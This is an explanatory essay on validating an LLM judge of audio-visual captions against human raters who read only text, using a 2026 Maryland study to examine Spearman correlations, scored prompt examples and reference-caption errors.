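# Validating an LLM judge of captions against human raters who see only text, using Spearman correlation

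## What is being validated, and the study used as the example

A captioning model takes an image, a sound recording or a video and describes it in ordinary language. Researchers who build or study these models usually need to grade hundreds or thousands of descriptions at a time. Paying people to do this is slow and expensive, so most teams compute a score automatically. They measure how close the model's description, called the candidate caption, is to a reference caption, which is a description of the same material that they treat as correct.

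In recent years many teams have handed that comparison to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. An LLM used this way, called an LLM judge, receives the candidate and the reference as text and returns a score. Its scores need to be checked before anyone relies on them. A common check is to have a few people score a sample of the same captions, reading only the texts as the judge does, and to report how closely the two sets of scores correspond. This is usually measured with Spearman's rho, a correlation between two sets of ranks that runs from −1 to 1, and a value around 0.8 is generally considered strong agreement. It is harder to say how much such a value establishes about the judge, or about a research conclusion that rests on the judge's scores.

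### Why counting shared words fails

Before LLM judges, automatic scoring mostly meant counting words. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, devised for machine translation. It works on n-grams, runs of one, two, three or four consecutive words. For each length n, a program finds the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and it credits a repeated word no more often than that word occurs in any single reference. Without this cap, a candidate consisting of "the" seven times over would score 7 out of 7 against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2 out of 7. The four shares, $p_1$ to $p_4$, then go into a geometric mean, and a brevity penalty (BP) lowers the result if the candidates are shorter overall than the references:

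$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) adapted the idea to image captions. It uses the same n-grams but gives more weight to those that are frequent in the references for the image being captioned. It gives less weight to n-grams that appear in the references for many images, since these carry little information. The score is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's weighted counts and those of each reference.

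Both scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but neither takes meaning into account. Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) illustrate the problem in *SPICE* with two pairs of captions from a standard image dataset. In the first pair, one caption describes a young girl on a tennis court and the other a giraffe in a green field, but the overlap is high because both contain the phrase "standing on top of a". The second pair describes the same image, one caption as a pot of diced veggies and the other as a pan with chopped vegetables in it, but the two captions have no words in common.

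Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU need only match human judgment on average over a whole test set, where quirks of wording should cancel out. This works inconsistently for image captions. Anderson and colleagues compared average metric scores with human judgments for the 15 entries in a 2015 captioning contest and a set of human captions. CIDEr correlated at 0.43, and four-word BLEU at 0.05, with the share of captions that people found at least as good as a human's. CIDEr's correlation with people's ratings of correctness alone was 0.81. So a metric that can fail to distinguish a giraffe from a girl may still reach a correlation of 0.8 if scores are averaged over enough captions and compared with the right human judgment.

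Audio captions have the same problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?*, give the example of a reference that describes paper crackling while a woman speaks in the background. One candidate, "Young woman speaking with crinkling noise", describes both sounds correctly in different words. Another, "Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking", mentions wind that isn't in the reference and omits the paper, but shares the words "lightly", "female" and "speaking" with the reference. CIDEr gives the accurate caption 0.11 and the mistaken one 0.41. Adding the meaningless words "and in the" to the end of the mistaken caption raises its score to 0.64.

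Zhou and colleagues also tested the scores against human judgement. Raters listened to a clip and chose the better of two captions, and the researchers counted how often each score was higher for the chosen caption. On clips from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds, single-word BLEU matched the raters' choice 62.4% of the time and CIDEr 71.0%. When a machine had written both captions, which is the case that matters for comparing models, the figures fell to 50.3% and 61.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

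*BRACE* (2025), a later benchmark for methods of scoring audio captions, points out that the captioning systems in that test are outdated, so the exact percentages may not carry over. There is little reason to expect better percentages with newer systems, though. Current models write long descriptions, and Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *CapProbe* that word overlap suits these especially badly because there are so many valid ways to describe something in detail. When a model describes picture and sound in one chatty paragraph, counting shared words also can't show which of them were about the sound.

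### Asking a language model instead

*CLAIR* (Chan, Petryk and colleagues, 2023) asks an LLM directly to score captions. The prompt contains the candidate and reference captions and asks how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that both describe the same image, with a reason for the answer. It includes no scored examples, and the LLM never receives the image. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the scores agreed with expert ratings on the Flickr8K-Expert dataset at 0.616 on Kendall's tau (another rank correlation), compared with 0.439 for CIDEr and 0.323 for single-word BLEU. The human raters agreed with each other at 0.736. On another dataset, the lead over CIDEr was smaller, 0.296 to 0.262. As far as Chan and colleagues knew, theirs was the first paper to replace text-similarity measures with scores taken straight from an LLM, although they noted parallel work on chatbot answers.

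An LLM judge of captions still follows that outline. A program inserts the two captions into a fixed prompt, the LLM writes a number and usually a justification, and the program extracts the number and averages it over all the captions in a test. The LLM can recognise that "crinkling noise" and "paper crackling" may describe the same event, so the method avoids the worst failures of word counting.

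Huang and colleagues object that LLM judges' scores shift with the wording of the prompt and from one run to the next, and that the judges tend to favour longer or more fluent text whether or not it is accurate. In their own benchmark, an LLM answers multiple-choice questions about an image using only the caption, instead of scoring the caption directly. The caption's grade depends on how many answers are correct.

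Some of these complaints concern reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Others concern validity, which is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable but not valid, because it consistently gives the wrong weight.

LLM judges can have the same fault. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven of them in four domains, using edits that left what was being judged unchanged and edits that changed it slightly. At comparable settings, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict after the first kind of edit and only 0.319 for responding to the second.

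### The Maryland study

The Maryland study, *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026), by Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues at the University of Maryland, is mainly about a failing of audio-visual language models, not about judging captions. These models take in a video with its soundtrack and answer in text, but they neglect the sound. In the study's example, a blue car and a woman walking a dog are visible but silent in a street scene, while an ambulance siren sounds out of view. Prompted to describe the scene, such a model reports a car engine and a barking dog and omits the siren. On their project page, Selvakumar and colleagues call this a bias "to see, then guess what they should be hearing".

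Most of the paper is about where inside the model the sound gets lost, and why. The authors track how much weight the model gives to sound and picture at each layer, decode what its internal representations of the sound contain, block the route from picture or sound to the output, and compare the model with a related model that cannot process sound. In several of these experiments, they use the LLM judge to measure how good a caption is before and after a change.

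Ordinary videos are a poor test of whether a model uses the soundtrack, because picture and sound usually agree, and a model that ignored the sound could still guess at barking from a visible dog. The Maryland test set therefore combines 250 factual clips, which keep their own soundtrack, with 250 counterfactual clips, in which an unrelated soundtrack replaces the original. All 500 clips come from *AudioCaps* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of ten-second YouTube excerpts for which crowdworkers wrote short descriptions of the sound. Each clip in its test portion has five descriptions of about ten words each.

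Selvakumar and colleagues chose the replacements by comparing captions. They converted the sound captions and a picture caption for each clip into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when texts have similar meanings, and computed the cosine similarity of every soundtrack to every picture. They then used a matching algorithm to assign each video one soundtrack while keeping the similarities as low as possible, and kept the 250 pairs with the lowest values, around 0.498. In one pair, a black bird sits on a wire with its beak open while the soundtrack has a man talking, running water and some tapping.

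Each model under test received the instruction "describe what you see and hear". The judge is Qwen3-32B, an openly available LLM that generates a chain of reasoning before it answers. It gives each candidate caption two fidelity scores between 0 and 1, one for how well the caption matches the sound reference and one for how well it matches the picture reference. The sound references are the AudioCaps descriptions. GPT-4.1 drafted the picture references, and the authors reviewed them. Each score has its own prompt, which includes scored in-context examples meant to align the judge's use of the scale with human scoring.

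A clip of a small white dog chasing a chicken illustrates the procedure. In the factual version, the sound reference includes a rooster, a dog yelping and barking, and a man laughing and then speaking. The model VideoLLaMA described barking, growling and clucking. The judge gave this description 0.8 for sound, noting that it left out the man's laughter. In the counterfactual version, the soundtrack is someone typing on a keyboard in a quiet room. VideoLLaMA again described a barking dog, and the judge gave the description 0.0 for sound.

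The main result is for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni, the paper's central model. Its fidelity for sound was 60% on factual clips and 23% on counterfactual ones. These percentages are presumably the judge's scores averaged over the clips, although the authors do not say so. They also report a relative loss of "up to 56%" across the models they tried, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 60% to 23%, a relative loss of 62%.

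Other findings also depend on the judge. The authors adapted it to rate whether the words they decoded from inside Qwen2.5-Omni covered the sounds in the reference, which gave a score of 61.4%. The gap between that figure and the 23% for the written captions is their main evidence that the model registers the sound internally but fails to use it. Two other models show a similar gap on counterfactual clips: MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% for decoded words and 22.1% for captions, and VideoLLaMA 2.1 scored 59.9% and 34.1%. When the authors blocked the route from the picture to the output in the final layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, its fidelity for sound on counterfactual clips, also scored by the judge, improved by about 50%, which they take as proof that vision interferes with hearing.

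### How the authors checked the judge

The evidence that the judge's scores are reliable enough for this use comes from a human study, described in two short paragraphs in the supplement to *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*. The authors sampled 200 captions, 100 for factual clips and 100 for counterfactual ones. Two graduate students "familiar with audio-visual content" independently rated every caption on the same scale from 0 to 1, with separate ratings for sound and picture. Before the rating began, the authors briefly introduced the students to the judge's rubric and let them clear up anything ambiguous.

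The student raters saw only the candidate caption and the reference captions for sound and picture. The authors withheld the videos so that the human task would match the judge's and the study would scale.

Between the human ratings and the judge's scores, Spearman's rho came to 0.816 for sound and 0.732 for picture. In the main text the authors call this a strong correlation with human judgments, and they report nothing else from the exercise. Several things that a reader might look for are absent from both the paper and the supplement:

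- The agreement between the two students. They rated independently, so the data for computing it exist.
- The way the authors combined two sets of human ratings into the one that they correlated with the judge. They may have averaged them, or computed a coefficient for each student and averaged those.
- The source of the 200 captions. The paper tests several captioning models, and the description of the human study does not name the one or ones that wrote the sample.
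- Separate coefficients for factual and counterfactual clips. The authors sampled equal numbers of both, but give only one value of rho for sound and one for picture.
- Confidence intervals, or any other indication of how far 0.816 and 0.732 might move with a different sample of 200.

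## How scored examples in the prompt set the judge's scale

Qwen3-32B achieved the correlations of 0.816 and 0.732 with two specific prompts, one for sound and one for picture. With different prompts, the model would give different scores. Selvakumar and colleagues print both prompts in full. Each contains four captions that already have a score and a reason, to calibrate the judge.

The prompt shows the model four scored captions before each new one. The model computes its answer from all the text in the prompt, so these examples affect the score it gives. This kind of calibration doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

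### The prompt from top to bottom

The sound prompt begins with the task, which is to evaluate how accurately the candidate caption describes the audio compared with the reference caption. It then instructs the judge not to reward or penalise anything in the candidate about the picture, but to penalise any sound the model has made up. The four examples follow, each with a candidate, a reference, a score and a reason of a few sentences. The new candidate and reference come next, with a request for a "precise" value between 0 and 1 and a reason.

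The picture prompt has the same layout as the sound prompt, with the roles of picture and sound reversed. It also has an extra sentence stating that the authors don't expect much detail, so an accurate high-level description is enough.

These instructions leave most of the scale undefined. An invented sound should lower the score, but the prompt doesn't specify by how much. The instructions for sound don't mention omissions, so a judge that followed them literally could give full marks to a caption that reported one sound out of five and invented none. In the sound prompt, only the four examples can show the judge how omissions should affect the score.

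The reasons that come with the scores are less informative than they look, since they only summarise the reasoning Qwen3-32B did before answering. Selvakumar and colleagues value these summaries because they make the scores interpretable, but a judge can give coherent reasons for wrong answers. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, tested four small LLMs as judges of whether chatbot answers comply with European regulation. Mistral 7B's reasons clearly supported its scores 92.7% of the time. On a separate set of cases with known answers, it got 51.5% of the yes-or-no questions right, barely better than chance.

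### What examples can settle, and how they mislead

A score between 0 and 1 has no fixed meaning until someone defines it, so raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose the reference says that a man laughs and then a baby cries, and the caption mentions only the baby. One rater might give 0.5 because the caption has one of the two sounds, another might give 0.3 because the laugh is hard to miss, and a lenient rater might give 0.7. A scored example can define what the numbers mean, and the Maryland sound prompt includes this case with a score of 0.5. Examples can also show whether a caption that leaves out a real sound should score higher or lower than one that adds a false sound.

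Anchoring, the pull that an earlier number exerts on a later estimate whether or not the number is relevant, can also mislead the judge. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) point out that an LLM may rate the same response differently depending on which other examples it has seen. They treat this as a reason to supply a scored example, since a fixed anchor should steady the scale. It is equally a reason to choose the example carefully, because a badly scored one exerts the same pull.

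A judge may fall back on the scores it has seen in the prompt and neglect the values in between. It may also give more weight to the last example. Dussert's experiments show how much order can matter in a judge's prompt, although they varied the order of questions rather than examples. Shuffling the four questions on a data-privacy checklist lowered one judge's agreement with the correct answers from 77.5% to 52.5%, while reversing them raised it to 82.5%. The Maryland prompts always present their examples in the same order. The last score the judge reads before a new caption is 0.70 in the sound prompt and 0.0 in the picture prompt.

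### The eight Maryland examples

The table gives the content of the examples in the order in which the judge reads them.

| Prompt | Reference caption | Candidate caption | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Drilling, music, a man speaking | A drill, but also birds, rustling and a sigh | 0.25 |
| Sound | A man laughs, then a baby cries | A baby that looks as if it might be crying; unclear background noise | 0.5 |
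| Sound | A vehicle engine running smoothly | The hum of an engine, but also wind | 0.80 |
| Sound | An engine revs repeatedly | An engine starting up with a loud rumble | 0.70 |
| Picture | A pigeon walks on grass and takes off; the camera follows it | Several pigeons, one walking and some flying; trees and a building | 0.9 |
| Picture | A baby held facing an adult becomes distressed | A baby in someone's arms, mouth open, perhaps crying | 0.8 |
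| Picture | A man enters an office-like room, is startled and raises his arms | A man walking through a room; his clothes and the furnishings in detail | 0.6 |
| Picture | The same man in the same room | A person standing in a calm, well-lit room and looking to one side | 0.0 |

The deductions in the sound examples are hard to reconcile, because a minor fault lowers the score more than a moderate one. In the car example, the caption loses 0.2 for one invented sound (the wind), which is said to deserve a "moderate penalty". In the engine example, the caption has the engine starting up when it should be revving repeatedly. It loses 0.3 for this, although the fault is described as a "relatively minor omission".

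The drilling example suggests yet another penalty for false sounds. The caption includes one of the three real sounds, which might be worth a third of the marks, and adds three false ones, but the score only drops to 0.25. This and the car example both fit a rule that false sounds take off a fifth to a quarter of what the caption has earned, almost regardless of how many there are. Other rules fit equally well, and the judge has to infer one from only four examples.

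The scores that Selvakumar and colleagues print for a dozen captions suggest that the judge didn't apply a consistent penalty either. In one clip, a man speaks while paper crumples. The candidate mentions the crinkling but omits the man, and the judge gave it 0.5. In another, horses neigh, snort and trot. The judge accepted "growls and grunts" as the neighing, noted that the candidate had left out the trotting and invented the sound of breaking wood, and again gave 0.5. The invention apparently didn't lower the score, even though it is the only kind of fault the prompt explicitly instructs the judge to penalise.

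The baby example has a more serious problem because it contradicts the instruction a few lines earlier not to reward visual description. The candidate caption says that the baby's mouth is open and that "it looks like it might be making a sound or crying", which is a guess from the picture rather than a report of crying. Yet it scores 0.5, and the reason given credits it with identifying baby sounds.

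The example also rewards the guesswork that the Maryland study set out to expose, because a judge that follows it gives a caption marks for sound for describing something that looks noisy. That guess works on factual clips, where things that look noisy usually are, but earns nothing on counterfactual clips. The leniency would therefore raise the factual average (60% for Qwen2.5-Omni) and barely change the counterfactual average (23%), making the gap between them look wider than it should. The published results don't show how often this happened, but the authors could find out by searching the captions for phrases like "looks like".

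The sound examples also leave both ends of the scale empty, with scores from 0.25 to 0.80. No example shows a caption that gets every sound wrong, and the average score on counterfactual clips is lower than that of any example.

The judge still gave scores outside the range from 0.25 to 0.80. It gave 0.0 to the caption that had a barking dog where the soundtrack was typing, and 1.0 to a later caption that got the typing right. There is a faint sign, though, that the judge copied scores from the prompt. All six of the printed sound scores (0.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0) are either an endpoint of the scale or a value from the prompt. The six picture scores, by contrast, include 0.7, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.88, none of which appears in the picture examples. Twelve scores chosen for illustration can't show whether the judge was copying, and 0.5 and 0.8 are round numbers that a judge might choose anyway.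 A histogram of all the judge's scores would answer the question.

A different fault in the picture examples is that some of the reasons don't fit the references next to them. The reason for the 0.9 includes an excuse for the caption's omission of snow patches and the pigeon's colour variation, and a suggestion that "walking" refers to a "spinning/rolling behavior", but the reference contains no snow, colours or spinning. In the reason for the 0.6, the caption gets credit for accurately describing the man's clothing, a clock, a bulletin board and a checkered floor, but the reference mentions only a man and an office-like room. These reasons seem to have been written from a fuller description of the clips than the judge receives.

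A judge that follows the 0.6 example will accept visual details it cannot check. In the car example from the sound prompt, wind that isn't in the reference counts as an invention. Treating the two differently may be justified, because a picture contains far more than any reference can list. But the prompts don't explain the difference, and the picture prompt also includes an instruction to penalise invented visual events.

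The score of 0.0 is odd too, because the reason given for it acknowledges that the caption does capture a person in a room. The 0.6 example has the same reference, and there the person and the room count in the caption's favour. Zero on this scale evidently means something closer to "misses everything that happens" than to "nothing matches". That is a defensible standard for video, but the gap between the two scores is large, given that the 0.6 caption's main additional merits are that it has the man walking and is more specific about the furniture.

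Style may be another cue. Seven of the eight candidates end by asking the user a chatty question, such as what they think about the video. The eighth is the plain description that scored 0.0. The VideoLLaMA and MiniCPM-o captions printed in the paper are also plain but scored well, so the judge doesn't give all plain captions low scores. Still, the examples evidently cover a narrower range of writing than the judge has to score.

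Selvakumar and colleagues don't say who set the eight scores. The remark in one reason that the judge "appropriately ignored" some audio "per instructions" reads as if an LLM that had seen the prompt wrote it. If an LLM did write the reasons, it may also have proposed the scores, and the examples would then mostly convey an LLM's idea of the scale. The authors may have checked and corrected them. They also report no run of the judge without the examples, so the reported correlations can't show whether the examples improved the judge.

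### Experiments with and without examples

Other researchers have made that comparison for other kinds of judging, and the results are less encouraging than the method's popularity suggests.

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, covered the most ground, with 29 grading tasks that included the quality of translations, the fluency of summaries and the safety of medical answers. They had three models from 2024 grade each task without examples. Then they added one example for every possible grade, using items on which the human graders had agreed, and counted how often the model's grade matched a human's exactly. Over ten random splits of the data, average agreement rose by 0.8 points for Claude-3 Sonnet and 1.14 for Mixtral 8x7B, and fell by 1.4 for Llama-3 70B.

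Agreement on some tasks changed much more than these averages. Claude's agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 4.5% to 35.6%, but its average change over the other 28 tasks was slightly negative. Mixtral's agreement on whether summaries were consistent with their sources fell from 68.8% to 12.0%. The researchers suspect that the longer prompts made the instructions harder to follow, but they didn't test this.

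The results on one medical task are particularly hard to reconcile with the idea that examples teach a judge what the labels mean. A nurse labelled many answers "not medical" where the models preferred "non-serious". This is a difference of convention, so one example of each label should have resolved much of it. But with the examples, Claude's agreement with the nurse rose only from 5.6% to 8.6%, and Llama's from 5.6% to 10.2%.

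van den Burg and colleagues did much better by leaving the judge alone and translating its grades afterwards. They fitted a linear mapping on up to 100 human-graded items per task. In effect, it replaces each grade from the judge with the grade that people most often gave to the same items. This took Claude to 79.9% on the nurse's task, and across all tasks and models it raised agreement by 142% in relative terms. Exact agreement flatters the method somewhat, since a mapping that merges two of the judge's grades into one can produce more matches while throwing away some of the judge's ordering. Still, the information about how people used the labels was there in a small number of graded items, and the models failed to extract it from the examples in the prompt.

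Lail and Markham looked at whether an example steadies a judge's scale. Their test was RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which each of 1,753 questions comes with four answers, one of them correct. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and succeeds if the correct one gets the highest score with no tie. Without an example, GPT-5.4 succeeded 71.7% of the time. The researchers then put one scored question and answer into the prompt, and varied what kind it was:

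- A correct answer from the same category of question gave 72.4%.
- An incorrect answer from the same category gave 73.8%.
- A correct answer from a different category gave 72.4%, the same as one from the right category.

Lail and Markham also tried a correct and an incorrect answer together, with a similar result. The gains are at most about two points, which is also about the margin of error on each figure. They disappeared when the researchers scored every answer eight times and averaged the scores. The judge then succeeded 81.5% of the time without an example and 81.7% with one. Lail and Markham conclude that the example had only been reducing random variation between calls, which averaging does more thoroughly. A single sentence stating what to look for in each category helped more, adding 3.0 points to one call and 2.1 points on top of the averaging.

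This is only limited evidence about the Maryland judge. The scores in Lail and Markham's examples came from GPT-5.4 itself, so the examples contained no human standard for the judge to learn. The test also depends only on which of four answers scores highest, so an example that moved all the scores closer to human ones would not have improved the result. The more relevant finding is that an example from the wrong category worked as well as one from the right category, which suggests that a judge can respond to the presence of a scored example without using much of its content.

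Dussert reports the clearest success. Putting five annotated examples for each regulatory criterion into the prompt raised agreement with the correct answers by 11.8 points for Gemma3 4B, 8.3 for Phi-4-mini and 5.1 for Mistral 7B. Qwen3 1.7B lost only 0.2 points overall because large changes cancelled out. It gained 43.7 points on recognising prompt injection (instructions to the chatbot hidden in a text) and lost 30 on human oversight. Dussert attributes this to anchoring. The experiment is small, with 44 cases and no more than ten per criterion, and Dussert estimates the uncertainty for a single criterion at 15 to 30 points in either direction.

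Two larger studies from 2026 found that examples did not fix the judges' main fault. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had LLMs use a detailed marking scheme to mark 224 answers by real high-school students to 14 exam problems. They gave the judge two marked answers to the same problem it was marking, one with a high score and one with a low score. With these examples, the share of answers that got exactly the expert's mark rose from 37.9% to 39.3% for Qwen 3.5 Plus and from 37.7% to 38.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. A second human marker, who marked 50 of the answers, matched the first on 82% of them.

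The judges often misjudged how many marks an error in these answers should lose. In one case Gemini noticed that a student had gone wrong in the second line of a simplification, but still gave credit for the later steps that followed from the error. It awarded 11 marks out of 14, while the expert gave 2. Scored examples are supposed to correct this, but they mostly didn't. Mao and colleagues had also collected answers written by LLMs, which Gemini marked much more accurately than these before any examples were added. Putting two examples in the prompt reduced its exact matches on the LLM answers from 67.6% to 58.5%.

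*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that judges kept avoiding low scores across 150,240 judgments, even when the prompt included scored examples. Six multimodal models, which could see the images, rated 626 pictures of food, clothing and buildings from 1 to 5 on questions of taste, where raters in the United States and mainland China tend to disagree. The researchers then added five examples with human ratings, one for each point on the scale. On the Chinese images, ratings of 1 or 2 made up 12.7% of ratings without examples and between 10.9% and 12.7% with them, depending on the set of examples. The share of 5s rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.

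The examples didn't bring the judges closer to the people who had rated those examples, either. On the Chinese images, the judges were already closer to the Chinese raters, and the examples moved them closer still, even when Americans had rated the examples. As in Lail and Markham's experiment, the presence of examples had more effect than their content.

Lee and colleagues' result makes it doubtful that a judge will use the whole scale just because the prompt's examples cover it. The Maryland judge, however, gave scores of 0.0 and 1.0 for sound without having seen an example of either. Matching a caption to a reference leaves less room for polite scoring than rating a meal does, and the lack of examples at the endpoints quite possibly did no harm.

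### Where examples seem to help

The strength of the judge may partly explain why scored examples succeeded in some studies and failed in others. Dussert's models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, started from a low level, while the judges in *RealMath-Eval* and *Jury Duty* were mostly among the strongest available at the time. But Mixtral was the weakest of van den Burg and colleagues' three models on most tasks, and the examples did it as much harm as good. Weak judges seem to have more to gain from examples and to be less predictable.

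Whether examples help may also depend on what the judge lacks. They should help if the judge can already identify the relevant facts and only needs to learn a convention, but not if it can't follow the material. Dussert's checklist fits this pattern because it depends on conventions that no model could guess, such as counting a chatbot's statement "I checked the drug interactions" as a false claim of human expertise. The nurse's labels don't fit, because they were also a convention and the examples barely helped.

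Examples can change a judge's scores a great deal, in either direction, and neither the size of the model nor the type of task reliably predicts which. None of these experiments involved scoring captions against references, and only *RealMath-Eval* had judges reason at length before giving a mark, as Qwen3-32B does. The effect of the examples on the Maryland judge is therefore unknown. The authors could easily measure it by rerunning the judge on the 200 captions that already have human ratings, once without the examples and once with them in a different order, and computing the correlations each time.

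### Keeping the examples out of the test

An experiment of that kind is fair only if the example captions are not also test captions. A judge can copy a caption's correct score if it is in the prompt, so its agreement with people on that caption is worthless as evidence. Mao et al. and Lee et al. both state that they excluded their examples from the items they scored, and van den Burg et al. used separate splits for training and evaluation. In all three studies, the examples brought little or no improvement.

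Dussert doesn't say where the examples came from. Five examples for each of five criteria makes 25, and the judges were then scored on 44 cases. The whole collection has only 49 cases, so Dussert either wrote separate examples, changed them from case to case, or scored the judges partly on cases that were already in the prompt. The last possibility would explain some of the gain.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a more careful procedure, for a judge that rates short stories on five qualities such as empathy and narrative complexity. The researchers set aside 20% of their 97 human-rated stories as a pool of possible examples and kept the rest for validation. They treated each pool story's five ratings as a point in space and used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into a given number of compact groups. They then picked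 representative stories from the groups, so the examples covered the different patterns of scores. This is considerably better than choosing examples by eye, which can produce a set like the sound scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.70 and 0.80.

The researchers tried three models with five, seven or ten examples, then combined the best set-up for each quality into one judge. Its Spearman correlation with average human ratings on the validation stories was 0.644, compared with about 0.51 for an earlier judge without examples. The earlier judge also used a different model, GPT-4o, so the difference can't be attributed to the examples alone. The 0.644 is also a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the best set-ups using the same validation stories.

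In the Maryland study, the eight examples appear to come from six different clips. Selvakumar and colleagues don't say whether they excluded these from the 200 captions in the human study. If they didn't, the direct effect is probably small, because six captions would be 3% of the sample. The way they arrived at the final prompts, which they don't describe, could matter more. People who write a judge's prompt usually try it out and adjust the wording or examples until the scores seem right. If Selvakumar and colleagues did this with captions that they later used in the human study, the correlation of 0.816 partly reflects how well they fitted the prompt to those captions, and it would be lower on new ones.

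Keeping the prompt's examples separate from the validation set protects against only one kind of error. After validating their judge of stories, the researchers applied it to 60 new pairs, each with one story by a model trained to reason at length and one by a model without that training. Human readers gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models, but the judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of the pairs. The judge's examples and validation set had both come from an older collection of 97 stories, in which the differences in quality were larger and easier to agree on.

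## What raters who see only text can and cannot check

A fidelity score should measure how well a candidate caption describes a clip, but the judge compares the candidate only with a reference caption that someone wrote for the clip. The score is right only if the reference describes the clip correctly and fully enough, and if the judge compares the two texts sensibly.

The students in the Maryland study never saw or heard the clips, so they could test only the second link, from reference to score, and not the first, from clip to reference. Their ratings show that Qwen3-32B compares captions much as a person would. If someone replaced all 200 clips and left the texts alone, the correlation for sound would still be 0.816.

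### How a faulty reference can raise agreement

The car example in the judge's sound prompt shows how the first link can fail. The caption loses 0.2 for mentioning wind because the reference mentions only an engine. The captioning model may well have invented the wind, but moving cars do make wind noise, and a person summing up ten seconds of sound in about ten words could easily leave it out.

If the wind is audible in the clip, the judge has deducted 0.2 for a correct detail. A student who reads the same reference and follows the same rubric makes the same deduction, and this agreement counts as evidence for the judge in the human study. A listener would give the caption full marks and prefer it to one that mentions only the engine, but the judge and the student would prefer the one without the wind.

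Shared mistakes like this can push the correlation up. Let $T$ be the score that a caption deserves given the clip, $E$ the error that comes from a faulty reference, and $e_J$ and $e_H$ the separate errors of the judge and the human rater. Their scores are then

$$J = T + E + e_J, \qquad H = T + E + e_H$$

If these parts are independent of each other, and the judge and the human are equally error-prone, the ordinary (Pearson) correlations are

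$$\text{corr}(J,H) = \frac{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_e^2}, \qquad \text{corr}(J,T) = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_T^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_e^2 = 0.3$. With perfect references ($\sigma_E^2 = 0$), the judge's scores correlate at 0.77 with the human's and at 0.88 with the scores the captions deserve. With poor references ($\sigma_E^2 = 0.5$), the correlation with the human's scores rises to 0.83, even though the correlation with the deserved scores falls to 0.75.

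Faulty references don't always inflate the correlation, because the independence assumption can fail. If detailed captions are better overall but also lose more marks for true details missing from the reference, these errors bring the scores closer together and can lower agreement. Even so, a high correlation is not evidence that the references are good.

The published value also sets only loose limits on how the judge would compare with people who heard the clips. Any three sets of scores for the same captions constrain each other's correlations. If $r_{JH}$ is the judge's correlation with the text-only raters and $r_{HL}$ is those raters' correlation with listeners, the judge's correlation with listeners must lie within

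$$r_{JH}\,r_{HL} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{JH}^2)(1-r_{HL}^2)}$$

Suppose the students' ratings for sound correlated at 0.8 with listeners' ratings, which is a fairly generous guess. With $r_{JH} = 0.816$, the judge's correlation with listeners could then be anywhere from 0.31 to almost 1.

Some of the examples that Selvakumar and colleagues print can't be settled from the text alone. For one clip, the references disagree about the material. The sound reference has a man speaking while paper crumples, and the picture reference has a hand picking up an object wrapped in plastic. One caption scored 0.5 for the crinkling because the judge counted its mention of plastic wrap as the paper. Another caption, which the model produced with the route from the picture blocked, scored 1.0. It describes paper crumpling and tearing while a man speaks excitedly, but neither reference shows whether anything tore or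 whether the man was excited.

For another clip, the picture reference describes aerial footage of a large Gothic building without naming it. VideoLLaMA called the building a cathedral in London in one caption and the Palace of Westminster in another. At least one caption is wrong, but the judge gave them 0.8 and 0.85 for picture. A student with only the reference would have no better way to check the building's name.

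### What the Maryland raters had in front of them

Unlike the sound references, the picture references began as GPT-4.1's captions. Selvakumar and colleagues report that these needed little correction because the scenes were mostly simple, but they don't say how many corrections were made. Reviewers also notice false statements more easily than omissions, and the problem in the wind example is an omission.

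Another risk of a model-written reference is that GPT-4.1 and the captioning model may misread a picture in the same way. The LLM judge and a text-only rater would then both give the candidate credit for repeating the error.

Even without the videos, the students apparently had different information from the judge. AudioCaps provides five descriptions per clip, but the printed sound prompt has space for one reference caption, and each of its examples has one. According to the supplement, the students had the sound captions, in the plural. Selvakumar and colleagues don't explain whether they ran the judge once per description and averaged the scores, or picked one description.

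This could matter if, for example, only one of the five descriptions mentions wind. A student who has all five won't deduct anything for it, while a judge working from one of the other four will. The disagreement would lower the correlation and reflect a real weakness in the judge's set-up.

The students also had the picture references while they rated the sound, but the judge's sound prompt contains only the sound reference. A student who knows that the clip shows a car in motion may not mark the caption down for the wind. This extra information may explain some of the gap between 0.816 and 1.

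The authors introduced the two student raters to the judge's rubric. The students needed some instruction to share an understanding of the scale, but the rubric also tells raters to penalise invented sounds, which a reader can identify only by their absence from the reference. The correlation therefore partly measures how similarly the students and the LLM follow the same instructions. It is unclear from the supplement whether the introduction included the four scored sound examples. If it did, the students learned the wind deduction directly. Their familiarity with audio-visual content could hardly correct for this without any audio or video.

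### Reasons to withhold the clip

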